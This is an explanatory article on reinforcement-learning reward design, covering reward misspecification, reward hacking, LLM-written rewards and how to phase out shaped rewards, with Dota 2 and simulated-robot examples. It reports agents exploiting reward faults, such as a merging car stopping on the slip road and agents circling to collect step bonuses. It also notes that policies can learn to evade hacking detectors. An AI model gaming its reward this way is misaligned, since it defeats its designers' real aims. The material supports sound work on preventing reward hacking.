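The last two tasks have no wall. The pixel agent starts with all 169 pixels off and loses reward for every pixel that differs from the target. If the target has ten lit pixels, switching on a random pixel is a mistake 94% of the time, so the agent soon learns never to switch anything on. The Minecraft agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes for a similar reason.

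Sibling Rivalry needs complete episodes and control over the starting point and goal, which would be hard to arrange for many physical robots. Its success also depended strongly on careful tuning of a setting, ε, in U-shaped mazes with long sides, where almost every point on the route scores worse than the dead end.

### When a more capable agent does worse

A reward can also work well for one agent and fail for a more capable one. Pan and colleagues tested this by writing nine imperfect rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing Riverraid. They trained each agent on one of these rewards and scored the agent on a separate "true" reward.

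"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" varied agents' ability mainly by changing the number of parameters in their neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. It also trained some agents for longer, let the cars control their acceleration more finely, and gave the epidemic agent better information by testing more of the population. With five of the nine rewards, larger networks earned a lower true reward.

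| Task | Fault in the reward | How the true reward fell as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of average journey time | Suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Suddenly |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Suddenly |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Without a sudden change |

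In the second traffic task, a car controlled by the agent has to join a busy motorway. Agents with smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little, while agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road. Suppose ten cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and a merging car would slow all eleven to 25. If it stops instead, the average speed is higher, at (10 × 30 + 0) / 11, or 27.3. But the people in the stopped car never arrive, so the average journey time rises.

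The epidemic agent with a larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals were visibly under pressure. This kept both infections and the average level of restriction low, but Pan and colleagues assumed that the public would resent strict rules without an obvious emergency. The agent's behavior counts as a failure only if one accepts their true reward. The same is true of the diabetes task, where larger networks reduced the patient's risk but the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented.

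The other four rewards caused no drop as networks grew, although one of them failed in another test. When the penalty for jerky movement in Riverraid was too small, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

Performance on the intended task can drop suddenly because a fault in the reward makes almost no difference until training searches enough behaviours to find an exploit. Suppose one possible behaviour in 1,000 exploits the fault, and training picks the behaviour with the highest reward among those it tries. A search through ten behaviours finds an exploit about 1% of the time, while a search through 5,000 finds one more than 99% of the time.

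*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* is a result from 2022, and its networks were small. In one traffic task, the network that Pan and colleagues used as a trustworthy comparison had a single hidden layer of four units. The exact thresholds therefore say little about current systems. Later theory supports the general mechanism. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers programs that learn from people's ratings of their answers, and splits the learned reward r into a genuine part q and a misleading part s:

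r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward matches the real aim. With α = 0.6, an answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0 earns 0.54, while one with q = 0.4 and s = 1 earns 0.64, so training favours the worse answer. The paper constructs a case in which training lowers the true rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked like a good predictor beforehand. The example is theoretical and doesn't test whether the drop is sudden.

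Pan and colleagues also found in simulations that a positive correlation between the imperfect and true rewards can be falsely reassuring. They measured the correlation over 30 episodes, once very early in training and once when the imperfect reward was highest. In most of the tasks where hacking occurred, the correlation was clearly positive both times, though lower at the later check. A designer who finds that a reward tracks the real goal under an early policy still has to repeat the test as the agent improves.

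They also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy and flagged the new one if the actions differed too much. Guessing would score 50%. The best result on any task was 88.9%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so even the better scores are uncertain. Where the true reward can be measured, these detectors are a poor substitute for measuring it.

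### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

A designer who sees a bad pattern usually changes the reward and trains again. Knox and colleagues found this habit in their driving survey but knew of no research on its consequences. Booth, Knox and colleagues then studied those consequences in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They also surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

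The test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The task score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 such rewards. They trained agents with Q-learning under different discount factors and learning rates, and with three algorithms that use neural networks. Some rewards that produced high task scores in one set-up produced low scores in another. They call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. Rankings of the rewards by task score were largely uncorrelated across set-ups.

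They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could, choosing the algorithm, its settings and the reward. Of these experts, 68% overfitted the reward to their choice of algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy wasn't the intended one, even in this simple grid.

Many of the experts rated how good each situation was and used that rating as its reward, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over all steps. Suppose a designer sensibly ranks the situations, giving 1 per step for not being hungry, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. If an agent that does the task properly spends 40 steps not hungry, 60 hungry but not thirsty, and 100 both hungry and thirsty, it earns 40 + 30 = 70. An agent that stands at the water and drinks avoids thirst on about 180 steps, so it earns about 90 without ever eating.

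Overfitting the reward also makes comparisons between algorithms unreliable. If a team tunes the reward for its own algorithm and then trains a rival algorithm on it, the rival may do worse only because the reward wasn't tuned for it. A designer can check for overfitting by retraining with a different discount factor or algorithm and comparing task scores.

Some checks on a reward don't depend on the learning algorithm. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward matches a person's preferences between patterns of behaviour. In a simple version, the designer ranks a few recorded episodes from best to worst and compares this ranking with the order of their returns. The paper warns that the measure may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

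### Debugging rewards written by a language model

Designers can now ask a large language model to write the reward code. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong when they do, and whether training logs help fix these problems. Its main tests used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to write rewards for small grid puzzles.

The generated rewards had two common faults and a rarer one. In the first, called reward flooding, small rewards at every step outweighed the reward for finishing. One generated reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, so 500 steps earned 10 points. The agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. In the second, the code misrepresented the environment, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions. The rarer fault was a bonus too small to guide the agent.

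Their procedure treats the generated reward as code to debug:

1. The model writes a reward from a description of the task, and a program checks that the code runs.
2. An agent trains on it for 500 episodes.
3. If the success rate is too low, a program checks the log. An average shaped reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggers a warning about hacking. An average shaped reward below 0.1 with a success rate below 10% triggers a warning that the shaping is too weak.
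4. The model receives its old code, the results and any warning, and writes a new version.
5. After at most three rounds, a new agent trains on the latest version for 3,000 episodes.

The table gives average success rates at the end of training, from ten runs each.

| Puzzle | No shaping | First version | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal (DoorKey-8×8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
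| Key in a corridor (KeyCorridor) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Key, door and box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| The same, with the door blocked | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Gap in a strip of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four connected rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the lava and four-room puzzles, agents trained without shaping did best. On DoorKey-8×8, 4,500 episodes without shaping brought the success rate to only 4.7%, so extra training doesn't explain the gain there.

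The warnings may not explain much of it either. The revision instructions included a general list of common faults, which the instructions for the first version did not. Revision with only the success rate and average reward reached 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding the list, still without the warnings, raised these to 87.6% and 70.7%.

Wang and colleagues then tested three models on both puzzles, with the same detailed instructions from the start. The revisions helped most when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for KeyCorridor, where success rose from 84.2% to 99.9%. With Haiku on the same puzzle, success fell from 52.1% to 46.5%. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Another procedure generated two rewards, selected one by its results in a short trial, produced two revisions and kept the best version. It did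 at least as well with the same number of episodes and calls to the model. There is therefore better evidence for describing common faults to the model than for automatic warnings.

Some of the warnings were also false alarms. In a small test with three runs, turning off the hacking warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. The problem was worse with simulated running robots, whose task has no definite point of success. The program recorded a success rate of zero and an average reward of about 2,000, so it reported hacking every time, and the model removed useful parts of the reward. A one-legged hopping robot trained this way averaged a return of 525, compared with 882 for one trained on the environment's default reward for the same number of episodes. A rule that looked for falling or stagnant returns stopped this false alarm but didn't reliably improve the robots' performance.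 A fourth rule, for detecting plateaus, needed more than 1,000 episodes of data, so it could never trigger in a 500-episode trial.

### The level-25 bug

A good task score doesn't show that the reward is correct. In June 2018, OpenAI's system for Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five players, was beating amateur teams and had won two of its first three games against a semi-professional team. OpenAI (2018) then reported that the code behind the wins over amateurs had contained several bugs, including one that gave a large negative reward for reaching level 25, even though players become stronger as they gain levels.

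OpenAI doesn't explain why the system played well despite the penalty for reaching level 25. Many games may have been decided before anyone reached that level. The training code also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each player's reward, so if everyone on both teams reached level 25, the penalties would roughly cancel. OpenAI compared the old code with a corrected version, but that version also fixed crashes during training, so the comparison can't show how much the penalty alone hurt performance.

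The forum user jsevillamol drew a more optimistic lesson in *jsevillamol's shortform*. This system performed well despite a serious mistake in its reward, although people often assume that training will magnify any small one. jsevillamol calls the case "hardly conclusive" and suggests deliberately distorting rewards to see how much error an agent can tolerate. Both readings fit the facts, because the other rewards were good enough to produce winning play, and winning did not reveal that one of them was wrong. Logging level changes separately would have shown a large negative number the first time a player reached level 25.

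### Repairing a reward without opening another loophole

The simplest fix is to reduce the weight of the term that the agent is exploiting. Filip Wolski, an engineer on the Dota 2 project, told The Register (2018) that the team had lowered the rewards for things like kills and gold in the hope that the system would concentrate on winning. If the log shows that the agent collects a term repeatedly, the designer can also grant that term only once per episode or convert it to the potential-based form, though neither change helps if the task reward is wrong.

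Pan and colleagues also suggest adding a detector like theirs to the reward, so that the agent is penalised for setting it off, but they point out that the policy would then be training against the detector. It could get more reward by finding bad behaviour that the detector misses, so the detector would have to be robust to a policy trained to evade it.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed an agent that treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment. For example, a designer might write a delivery robot's reward with only grass and paved paths in mind, and the robot might later come to a pond. Many rewards would have produced the same good behaviour on grass and paths, and some of them would score the pond very badly, so the robot plans a route around it. In the paper's experiments, this approach reduced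 harmful side effects, although the calculation is only approximate. An agent this cautious may also avoid new terrain that is safe.

Any patch can create a new fault, and Trott and colleagues warn that a fixed anti-goal may do this. In the example with the wall, if the starting cell is a permanent anti-goal, the reward is 0 after the fifth move and stays at 0 until the agent reaches the goal five moves later. The patch gets the agent to the opening, but the reward doesn't increase when the agent goes through. An agent that learns to stop there has moved from one plateau to another, and the designer can see this only by rechecking the task score and where episodes end after the patch.

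## Removing the shaped reward partway through training

A shaping term is most useful before the agent has found the goal. Once the agent succeeds regularly, it can learn from the task reward, but a term that isn't potential-based keeps biasing the policy towards whatever the designer chose to reward. Many designers therefore lower the term's weight to zero during training.

*AtomicRL* (2026), a paper on robots that carry out long sequences of manipulation steps, linearly reduces the weight of its shaping reward during training. Dense rewards sped up learning while the robot seldom succeeded, but as it improved they helped less and could draw training towards small local gains instead of finishing the task. Because the shaping term is potential-based, it doesn't change which policy is best, so reducing its weight affects only how training reaches that policy.

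How much removal helps depends on how strong and how misleading the shaping term is. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) builds its shaping term from statistics of the agent's best past attempts. In a small test, the experimenters reversed the term to favour the wrong actions and gave it a high weight of 2. The agent finished with a progress score of −0.805 when the shaping stayed constant and 0.990 when it faded out over 40 updates. An agent without shaping scored 0.995.

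On Atari games, where the shaped reward helped and had a weight of 0.5, fading it out made little difference. The median score was 156.6% of the human level with the fade and 154.9% without the fade. Fading also can't undo damage done early in training. With a weight of 2, the median was 99.5% even with the fade, compared with 152.6% without shaping.

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026), which trains agents to operate apps through the screen, found no benefit from fading out the shaped reward either. Without the fade, performance didn't fall, and on one set of tasks it rose slightly, to 62.0%. The paper attributes this to its milestones adapting during training, which keeps them in line with what the agent is doing.

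### What goes wrong when the reward stops at once

Suppose the corridor agent has learned the best policy with a bonus of 0.1 for every move to the right and γ = 0.9. In cell 1, it estimates a value of 1.09 for moving right and 0.97 for moving left. Without the bonus, the correct values are 0.90 and 0.73.

If the designer removes the bonus, these estimates still include it. The agent nearly always moves right, so the estimate for moving right falls first. When it drops below 0.97, the agent starts moving left in cell 1, although moving right is still better. The agent recovers only after it has moved left enough times to lower the estimate for moving left too.

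Algorithms that adjust a policy directly have a similar problem. Many of them compare each return with a prediction from a separate value estimator, and make an action less likely if the return is lower than predicted. Just after the shaped reward is removed, a perfect walk from cell 1 returns 0.90, but the estimator still predicts 1.09, so the algorithm makes the correct moves less likely.

A more serious problem is that the agent can lose the skill if it doesn't yet succeed often enough for the task reward to maintain it. If it succeeds in 2% of episodes and learns from batches of 20, then 67% of batches contain no success (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). In those batches, random variation and small penalties, for example on energy use, can change the policy without any task reward to counteract them. At a success rate of 50%, only about one batch in a million contains no success.

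A policy that loses a skill may not regain it. *Zero Collapse* (2026) describes this in a simulated auction where small changes in behaviour can cause a sudden change in reward. At one learning rate, all three training runs improved, then dropped to almost no reward and stayed there. At a rate ten times higher, runs collapsed much earlier. At a rate ten times lower, runs learned slowly and didn't collapse within 500 epochs. The experiment didn't remove a shaping term, so it shows that an agent can permanently lose what it has learned, but not how often removing shaping causes this.

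### Removing a potential exactly

With potential-based shaping, the designer can avoid the stale estimates altogether. The learned value V′ equals the true value minus the potential, so adding the potential back gives the true value:

V(s) = V′(s) + Φ(s)

In the corridor with potentials of 0, 1 and 2, the shaped values of cells 0, 1 and 2 are 0.81, −0.1 and −1. Adding the potentials gives 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which are the values under the task reward alone. The agent needs no retraining and can choose its actions without adding the potentials back. *Action Shaping* (2026) notes that a designer can remove this kind of shaping when deploying the agent, whichever algorithm trained it.

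If training is to continue, the correction matters. With the corrected values and the task reward R, the error that the estimator learns from is

R + γV(s′) − V(s) = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV′(s′) − V′(s)

As in Wiewiora's comparison, this equals the shaped learner's error, so the switch causes no jump. If the designer deletes the shaping term and forgets to add Φ back, there is a large one:

| Move | Error if Φ is added back | Error if it isn't |
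|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 2 |

In that case, the first two moves of a perfect walk look like mistakes. With a neural network, the designer can add Φ(s) to the output without changing the network.

If a potential scores both states and actions and changes during training, the agent must add back the potential's current value before comparing actions. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed why the 2015 method for turning any reward into a potential fails after the first action. The method used the initial potential instead of the current one, and because the initial potential was zero, adding it back corrected nothing.

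In a grid of four cells, with advice that pointed away from the goal, the original method never settled on the best policy, even with more exploration, while the corrected version did. But with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without shaping. The potential had kept changing, so the amount added back no longer matched the amounts included in earlier rewards.

### Lowering the weight on a schedule

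Most other shaping terms have no exact correction, so designers reduce them gradually. In linear annealing, the agent trains on R + wF, and the weight w falls by the same amount at each update. If w falls from 1 to 0 over 500 updates, each update changes the reward by 0.2% of the original term. This gives the value estimates time to adjust while the agent practises the task with both rewards.

The same method works for potentials if w stays constant within each episode, because wF is then itself potential-based, with potential wΦ. If w changes during the episode, the shaping terms no longer cancel. For example, if w is 1, 0.5 and 0 on the three moves through the corridor, the discounted shaping terms add up to 0.90 + 0.36 + 0 = 1.26 instead of 0.

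Bahrpeyma gives the form that avoids this, which puts the weight inside the potential:

F = γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s)

Here w is the weight when the agent leaves a state and w′ is the weight when it arrives in the next. If the weights at the four moments of the walk are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the terms are 0.45, −0.5 and 0, and their discounted total is 0.

Removing the shaped reward is also harder with algorithms that store past steps and learn from them later, because each stored reward reflects an old weight. Bahrpeyma explains that the designer can safely recalculate both parts of a stored shaping term with the current potential. Updating only the arrival part breaks the cancellation. Even consistent recalculation gives the value estimator a moving target, and the shaping theorems don't cover how well a neural network follows it. The designer should store the task reward separately from the shaping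 term so that the shaping term can be recalculated.

### Annealing in simulated sumo and football

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, ran one of the clearest comparisons between annealing a shaped reward and keeping it. They trained simulated four-legged and humanoid robots in four two-player games. An untrained humanoid can't stand, let alone win, so they began with a shaped reward, which they call an exploration reward.

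| Game | How to win | Exploration reward |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Reach the opposite side first | Forward speed, staying upright, closeness to the goal |
| You Shall Not Pass | The runner must reach the other side, and the blocker must stop it and stay standing | The runner's is the same as above; the blocker's is for staying upright and for the runner's distance from its goal |
| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or push it out of the ring | Staying upright, closeness to the centre |
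| Kick and Defend | The kicker must score, and the defender must prevent it | The kicker's is for speed, staying upright, closeness to the ball and the ball's closeness to the goal; the defender's is for staying upright in front of the goal and the ball's distance from it |

The exploration rewards also included small penalties for effort and impact. Bansal and colleagues took these terms from earlier work on walking and didn't tune the weights. The competition reward was usually 1,000 for winning and −1,000 for losing, and in sumo both robots got −1,000 for a draw. A successful defender got an extra 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end, so the competition reward didn't depend only on the result. The researchers kept these bonuses because they made the defending look more realistic.

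At step t, the agent received

α × (exploration reward) + (1 − α) × (competition reward, on the last step only)

The weight α fell linearly to 0 over 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend. Each round used 409,600 steps of experience, so the fade took about 205 million steps, or 410 million in Kick and Defend. This was typically 10–15% of training, and the robots trained on the competition reward alone for the rest.

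For comparison, the researchers trained other robots on the sum of both rewards throughout. They then played the two kinds against each other in sumo and Kick and Defend, averaging the results over 800 games at various stages of training. The robots trained with the annealed reward won more games and needed less experience.

The losing robots had learned to collect parts of the exploration reward. In sumo, they stood up and moved to the centre of the ring. In the kicking game, the defender stayed on its feet but didn't learn to defend. The kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, which made the kicker easy to stop.

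Some arithmetic shows why a sumo robot might stop attacking. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* explains that the team took an existing reward for walking, removed the term for speed and added a penalty for distance from the centre. A humanoid received 5 for every step on which its body stayed high enough, and γ was 0.995. Suppose that a match lasts 500 steps, that an attack decides it at step 100, and that the smaller terms are negligible. The returns are then:

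| Outcome | Both rewards | Competition reward only |
|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds | 1,000 | 606 |
| The attack fails | −212 | −606 |
| Both robots stand until time runs out | 837 | −82 |

According to the formula for idling, attacking is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 87% of the time when the robot receives both rewards. With the competition reward alone, a 43% success rate is enough, which a robot still learning to wrestle can reach much sooner.

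Bansal and colleagues compared annealing the exploration reward to zero only with keeping it at full strength, so their experiment doesn't show that the reward had to reach zero. A small permanent reward might have done less harm than a full-strength one. They did find that some exploration reward was crucial at the start, because the robots couldn't find the competition reward without it.

### Waiting until the agent is ready

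A fixed schedule doesn't depend on how well the agent is doing. If the robots had needed 600 rounds to learn to stand, a fade over 500 rounds would have ended too soon. A designer can instead lower the weight only when the success rate on test episodes passes a threshold. The weight should rise again only when the success rate falls below a second, lower threshold, so that chance variation doesn't keep switching it back and forth. With 100 test episodes and a standard error of about 5 percentage points, the designer might lower the weight when the success rate is above 60% and raise it when the rate is below 40%.

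Bahrpeyma lists a 2025 method by Kwon and colleagues that uses a threshold in this second direction. The method rewards progress through a formally specified task and revises that reward when the measured success rate falls below the threshold. It replaces the reward instead of adding to it, and its proof concerns progress through the task.

The switch can also happen separately in each episode. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* gives a base reward for partial progress only when an attempt fails. Removing this reward from failed attempts hurt performance more than any other change tested, and adding it to successful attempts also hurt performance. This kind of rule needs no schedule because the share of episodes with the extra reward falls as the agent improves, from 80% at a 20% success rate to 10% at a 90% success rate.

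Starting with a sparse reward and adding a dense one later sometimes works better. In *From Sparse to Dense* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents did this in simulated robot-arm and 3D navigation tasks, with a potential-based dense reward. The switch improved their performance and reduced the amount of experience they needed. This order can work only if the agent gains something from exploring with the sparse reward alone, and a humanoid that can't stand would probably gain very little.

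### Learning the weight

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the training process set the weight. Their method, BiPaRS, uses the reward

R(s, a) + z(s, a) × F(s, a)

where z is a weight that can differ for every state and action. Training alternates between two levels:

1. Update the policy to increase its return under the shaped reward.
2. Run the new policy and measure its task reward.
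3. Estimate how a small change in each weight would have changed the policy, and so the task reward.
4. Adjust the weights in the direction that raises the task reward, and repeat.

Suppose a shaping term makes the agent more likely to brake before a bend. The weight on that term rises if braking leads to a higher task return than the alternatives, and falls if it leads to a lower one. The weight can become negative, which turns the reward into a penalty.

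The third step is difficult because the weights affect the policy only through training. Hu and colleagues tried three approximations. In the first, the policy receives the weights as an extra input, so the algorithm can directly calculate how the policy responds to them. The second traces the effect of the weights through the latest policy update, and the last also includes their effect through earlier updates.

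The main test was a version of Cart Pole with a task reward of −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, and each result is an average of 20 runs. A helpful shaping term gave 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned. When the agent could choose between two pushes, PPO kept the pole up for 170 steps without shaping and almost 200 with it. In some runs, BiPaRS raised the shaping term's average weights from 1 to between 1.5 and 1.8, so it doesn't necessarily remove a shaping term once the agent has learned the task.

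The researchers then reversed the term so that it penalised the helpful pushes. Agents that used the reversed term unchanged did badly throughout. In the version with pushes of any strength, two forms of BiPaRS learned negative weights and reached about 180 steps, close to PPO without shaping. The form that gave the policy the shaping weights as an input reached 130.

A much simpler method, which learned one weight for the whole term, was faster than every form of BiPaRS in both of these tests. Separate weights helped only when the experimenters made the term helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for one leaning left. A designer who suspects that a term is good or bad as a whole should therefore try a single learned weight first.

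BiPaRS also can't help an agent that never receives a task reward, because no change to the weights then appears to affect that reward. This problem doesn't arise in Cart Pole, because an untrained agent drops the pole and receives the −1 from the first episode.

There is no proof that BiPaRS keeps the best policy unchanged. Of the 21 methods in Bahrpeyma's review that change an added reward during training, six have an exact guarantee of this kind. All six change the added reward according to the agent's experience, whereas BiPaRS chooses it by measured task performance. The review covers only a selection of the literature, so the lack of a performance-based method among the six may reflect which papers were included rather than a limit on what is possible.

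### Keeping advice out of the value estimates

Behboudian and colleagues avoid stale estimates by never adding the advice to the reward. Their method, PIES, learns two sets of values. Q(s, a) predicts the task reward alone, and A(s, a) predicts the total reward that the advice would give. When the agent isn't exploring at random, it takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

The advice's influence ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. The agent then continues learning without the advice.

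Suppose that in some state Q is 0.9 for turning left and 0.5 for turning right, and that A is 0 for left and 1 for right. The agent follows the advice and turns right as long as ξ is above 0.4, which lasts 30 episodes with C = 50 and three with C = 5. When the advice loses its influence, Q contains no leftover bonus for the agent to unlearn.

In the four-cell grid, PIES found the best policy even when the advice pointed away from the goal. Good advice helped only a little there because the task was easy. It helped more in a 20-by-20 grid and in Cart Pole, where PIES learned faster than an agent without advice.

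These results look better than a designer should expect, because Behboudian and colleagues tried several values of C and reported the best. In the small grid, that was 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C this way, and risks fading bad advice too slowly or good advice too quickly.

### Learning the task from shaped data

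An agent can also train two policies at once, one on the shaped reward and one on the task reward alone. The shaped policy collects the experience, and both policies learn from it. After training, the designer keeps only the task policy. It must be trained with an algorithm such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. PPO can't simply reuse that data.

Several shaped policies can collect the data together. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that policies with potential-based shaping all converge to the best policy for the task but behave differently while they learn. A group of them may therefore try a wider range of actions than one alone.

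The second learner may never test its own choices. If the shaped corridor agent always moves right, the second learner's estimate for moving left in cell 1 stays at its starting value. If that value is 1, moving left appears better than moving right, which is worth 0.9, so the second policy moves left the first time it takes control. The designer can prevent this by letting the second policy choose the actions in a growing share of episodes before the switch.

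### A protocol for each reduction

The following procedure suits any shaping term without an exact correction. Its thresholds come from simple arithmetic, and none of the experiments above tested it as a whole.

1. Save the policy, the value estimator, the optimiser's settings and the current weight.
2. Run 200 test episodes without learning, and record the success rate on the task reward alone.
3. Check how many recent training batches contained no success. With 20 episodes per batch, the success rate must be about 21% to keep this below 1% of batches. If it is lower, keep the weight where it is.
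4. Reduce the weight by a quarter of its original value. If possible, continue a second run from the same saved point with the old weight.
5. Let the value estimator adjust before the policy changes much, for example by training only the estimator for the first few dozen updates.
6. Repeat the 200 test episodes at regular intervals, and compare the success rate with the earlier one and with the second run.

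If the true success rate is 80%, the difference between two tests of 200 episodes each has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a fall of more than about 8 points is probably not due to chance. The second run shows whether performance would have fallen anyway.

To tell a temporary dip from a lost skill, the designer also needs the average value error, meaning the task return minus the estimator's prediction. These invented figures show two runs after the same reduction:

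| Updates since the reduction | Dip: success rate | Dip: value error | Lost skill: success rate | Lost skill: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −0.30 | 80% | −0.30 |
| 50 | 65% | −0.15 | 45% | −0.20 |
| 100 | 72% | −0.05 | 12% | −0.08 |
| 200 | 82% | 0.00 | 1% | 0.00 |

The value error shrinks to zero in both runs, even the one that lost the skill, because there the estimator has learned to predict failure. A low success rate is therefore a clear sign of trouble once the error has settled, but less worrying while the error is still large.

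The designer should revert sooner if the success rate falls below the level in step 3, because many batches then no longer contain a success, and the agent is losing the experience it needs to recover. Restoring the old weight alone may not be enough, since the agent would have to relearn the skill, so the designer should reload everything saved in step 1 and try a smaller reduction.

If even small reductions in the shaped reward's weight fail repeatedly, the agent probably can't yet do the task without that reward, and the designer should keep training at the current weight. After the weight reaches zero, training should continue for much longer than the reduction took. Bansal and colleagues trained their robots this way, and the robots' most complex moves were not specifically rewarded.

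## Training on the final outcome alone

A designer who leaves shaping out from the start has nothing to remove later, but the agent usually learns more slowly. OpenAI's work on Dota 2 provides one of the few measurements of this slowdown in a hard task. OpenAI trained its main system on a heavily shaped reward and two other agents only on the result of the game.

### The shaped reward in Dota 2

In Dota 2, each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the opposing base. Heroes earn gold and experience points by killing creeps, small computer-controlled units that march towards the enemy base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's system chose an action every 0.133 seconds, so it made about 20,000 decisions before each result.

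Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the reward for OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions in April 2019. The team wrote it at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and changed it little afterwards. These are some of its terms:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
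| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining 1,000 experience points | 2 | The hero who gains them |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | The hero who strays |

The designers attached a small penalty to killing an enemy to keep the total reward in proportion, because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience.

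At one stage, all five heroes walked around together and fought whoever they met, which brought high rewards in the short term but gave up the resources elsewhere on the map. To correct this, the team began assigning heroes to particular areas and penalising them for leaving. In a later test, this turned out to have made little difference.

In one of three adjustments to these rewards, the code multiplied all but the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and would otherwise collect most of their reward late in the game. A barracks destroyed after 30 minutes therefore earned 6 × 0.6³ = 1.30, while a win still earned 5.

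The second adjustment subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward. If all ten heroes gather 1,000 gold, each hero's reward is 6 − 6 = 0, so two teams can't both gain reward by collecting gold and avoiding each other.

The last adjustment, called team spirit, set how far the heroes on a team shared their rewards:

final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

Suppose one hero earns 6 and its four teammates earn nothing, so the average is 1.2. With τ = 0, that hero keeps all 6. With τ = 0.5, it gets 3.6 and the others get 0.6 each. With τ = 1, everyone gets 1.2. OpenAI raised τ from 0 to 1 during training. In short test runs, τ = 0 worked best at the beginning, when heroes were learning basic skills, but τ = 0.5 soon overtook it.

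Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they point out that its guarantee doesn't apply. One reason is that a hero who loses gold keeps the reward for gaining it, and earns a second reward for gaining the same gold again.

An accidental discovery during debugging suggests that the shaped reward left the finished system weaker than it could have been. A team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made it win about 55% of its games against the unmodified version. Both versions earned about the same shaped reward, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had never found the improvement. A reward for winning alone would at least have favoured the modified version.

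### Rewarding only the result

OpenAI's first Dota 2 agent, shown in 2017, played a simpler, one-on-one version of the game and was trained with a shaped reward. OpenAI then tried a plain reward for winning or losing, and it worked. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, had correctly guessed that the first agent's reward was shaped, because he thought that a plain reward was barely possible.

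Without shaping, the agent learned about ten times more slowly. Its progress stalled for a while midway through training, whereas OpenAI's shaped runs usually improved smoothly. It finished with a TrueSkill rating of 70, which OpenAI describes as the level of semi-professional players. The best shaped agent for the same game reached 90.

TrueSkill is a rating system that OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* compares to the Elo ratings used in chess. It estimates skill from game results, so the difference between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins. On the scale that Berner and colleagues later used for five-a-side games, a difference of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80% of the time, so a 20-point difference would mean winning about 98% of the time. The 98% figure is only a rough guide to the 2018 result, because the two scales differ. On the later scale, a simple scripted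 agent that can't beat amateurs rates about 105.

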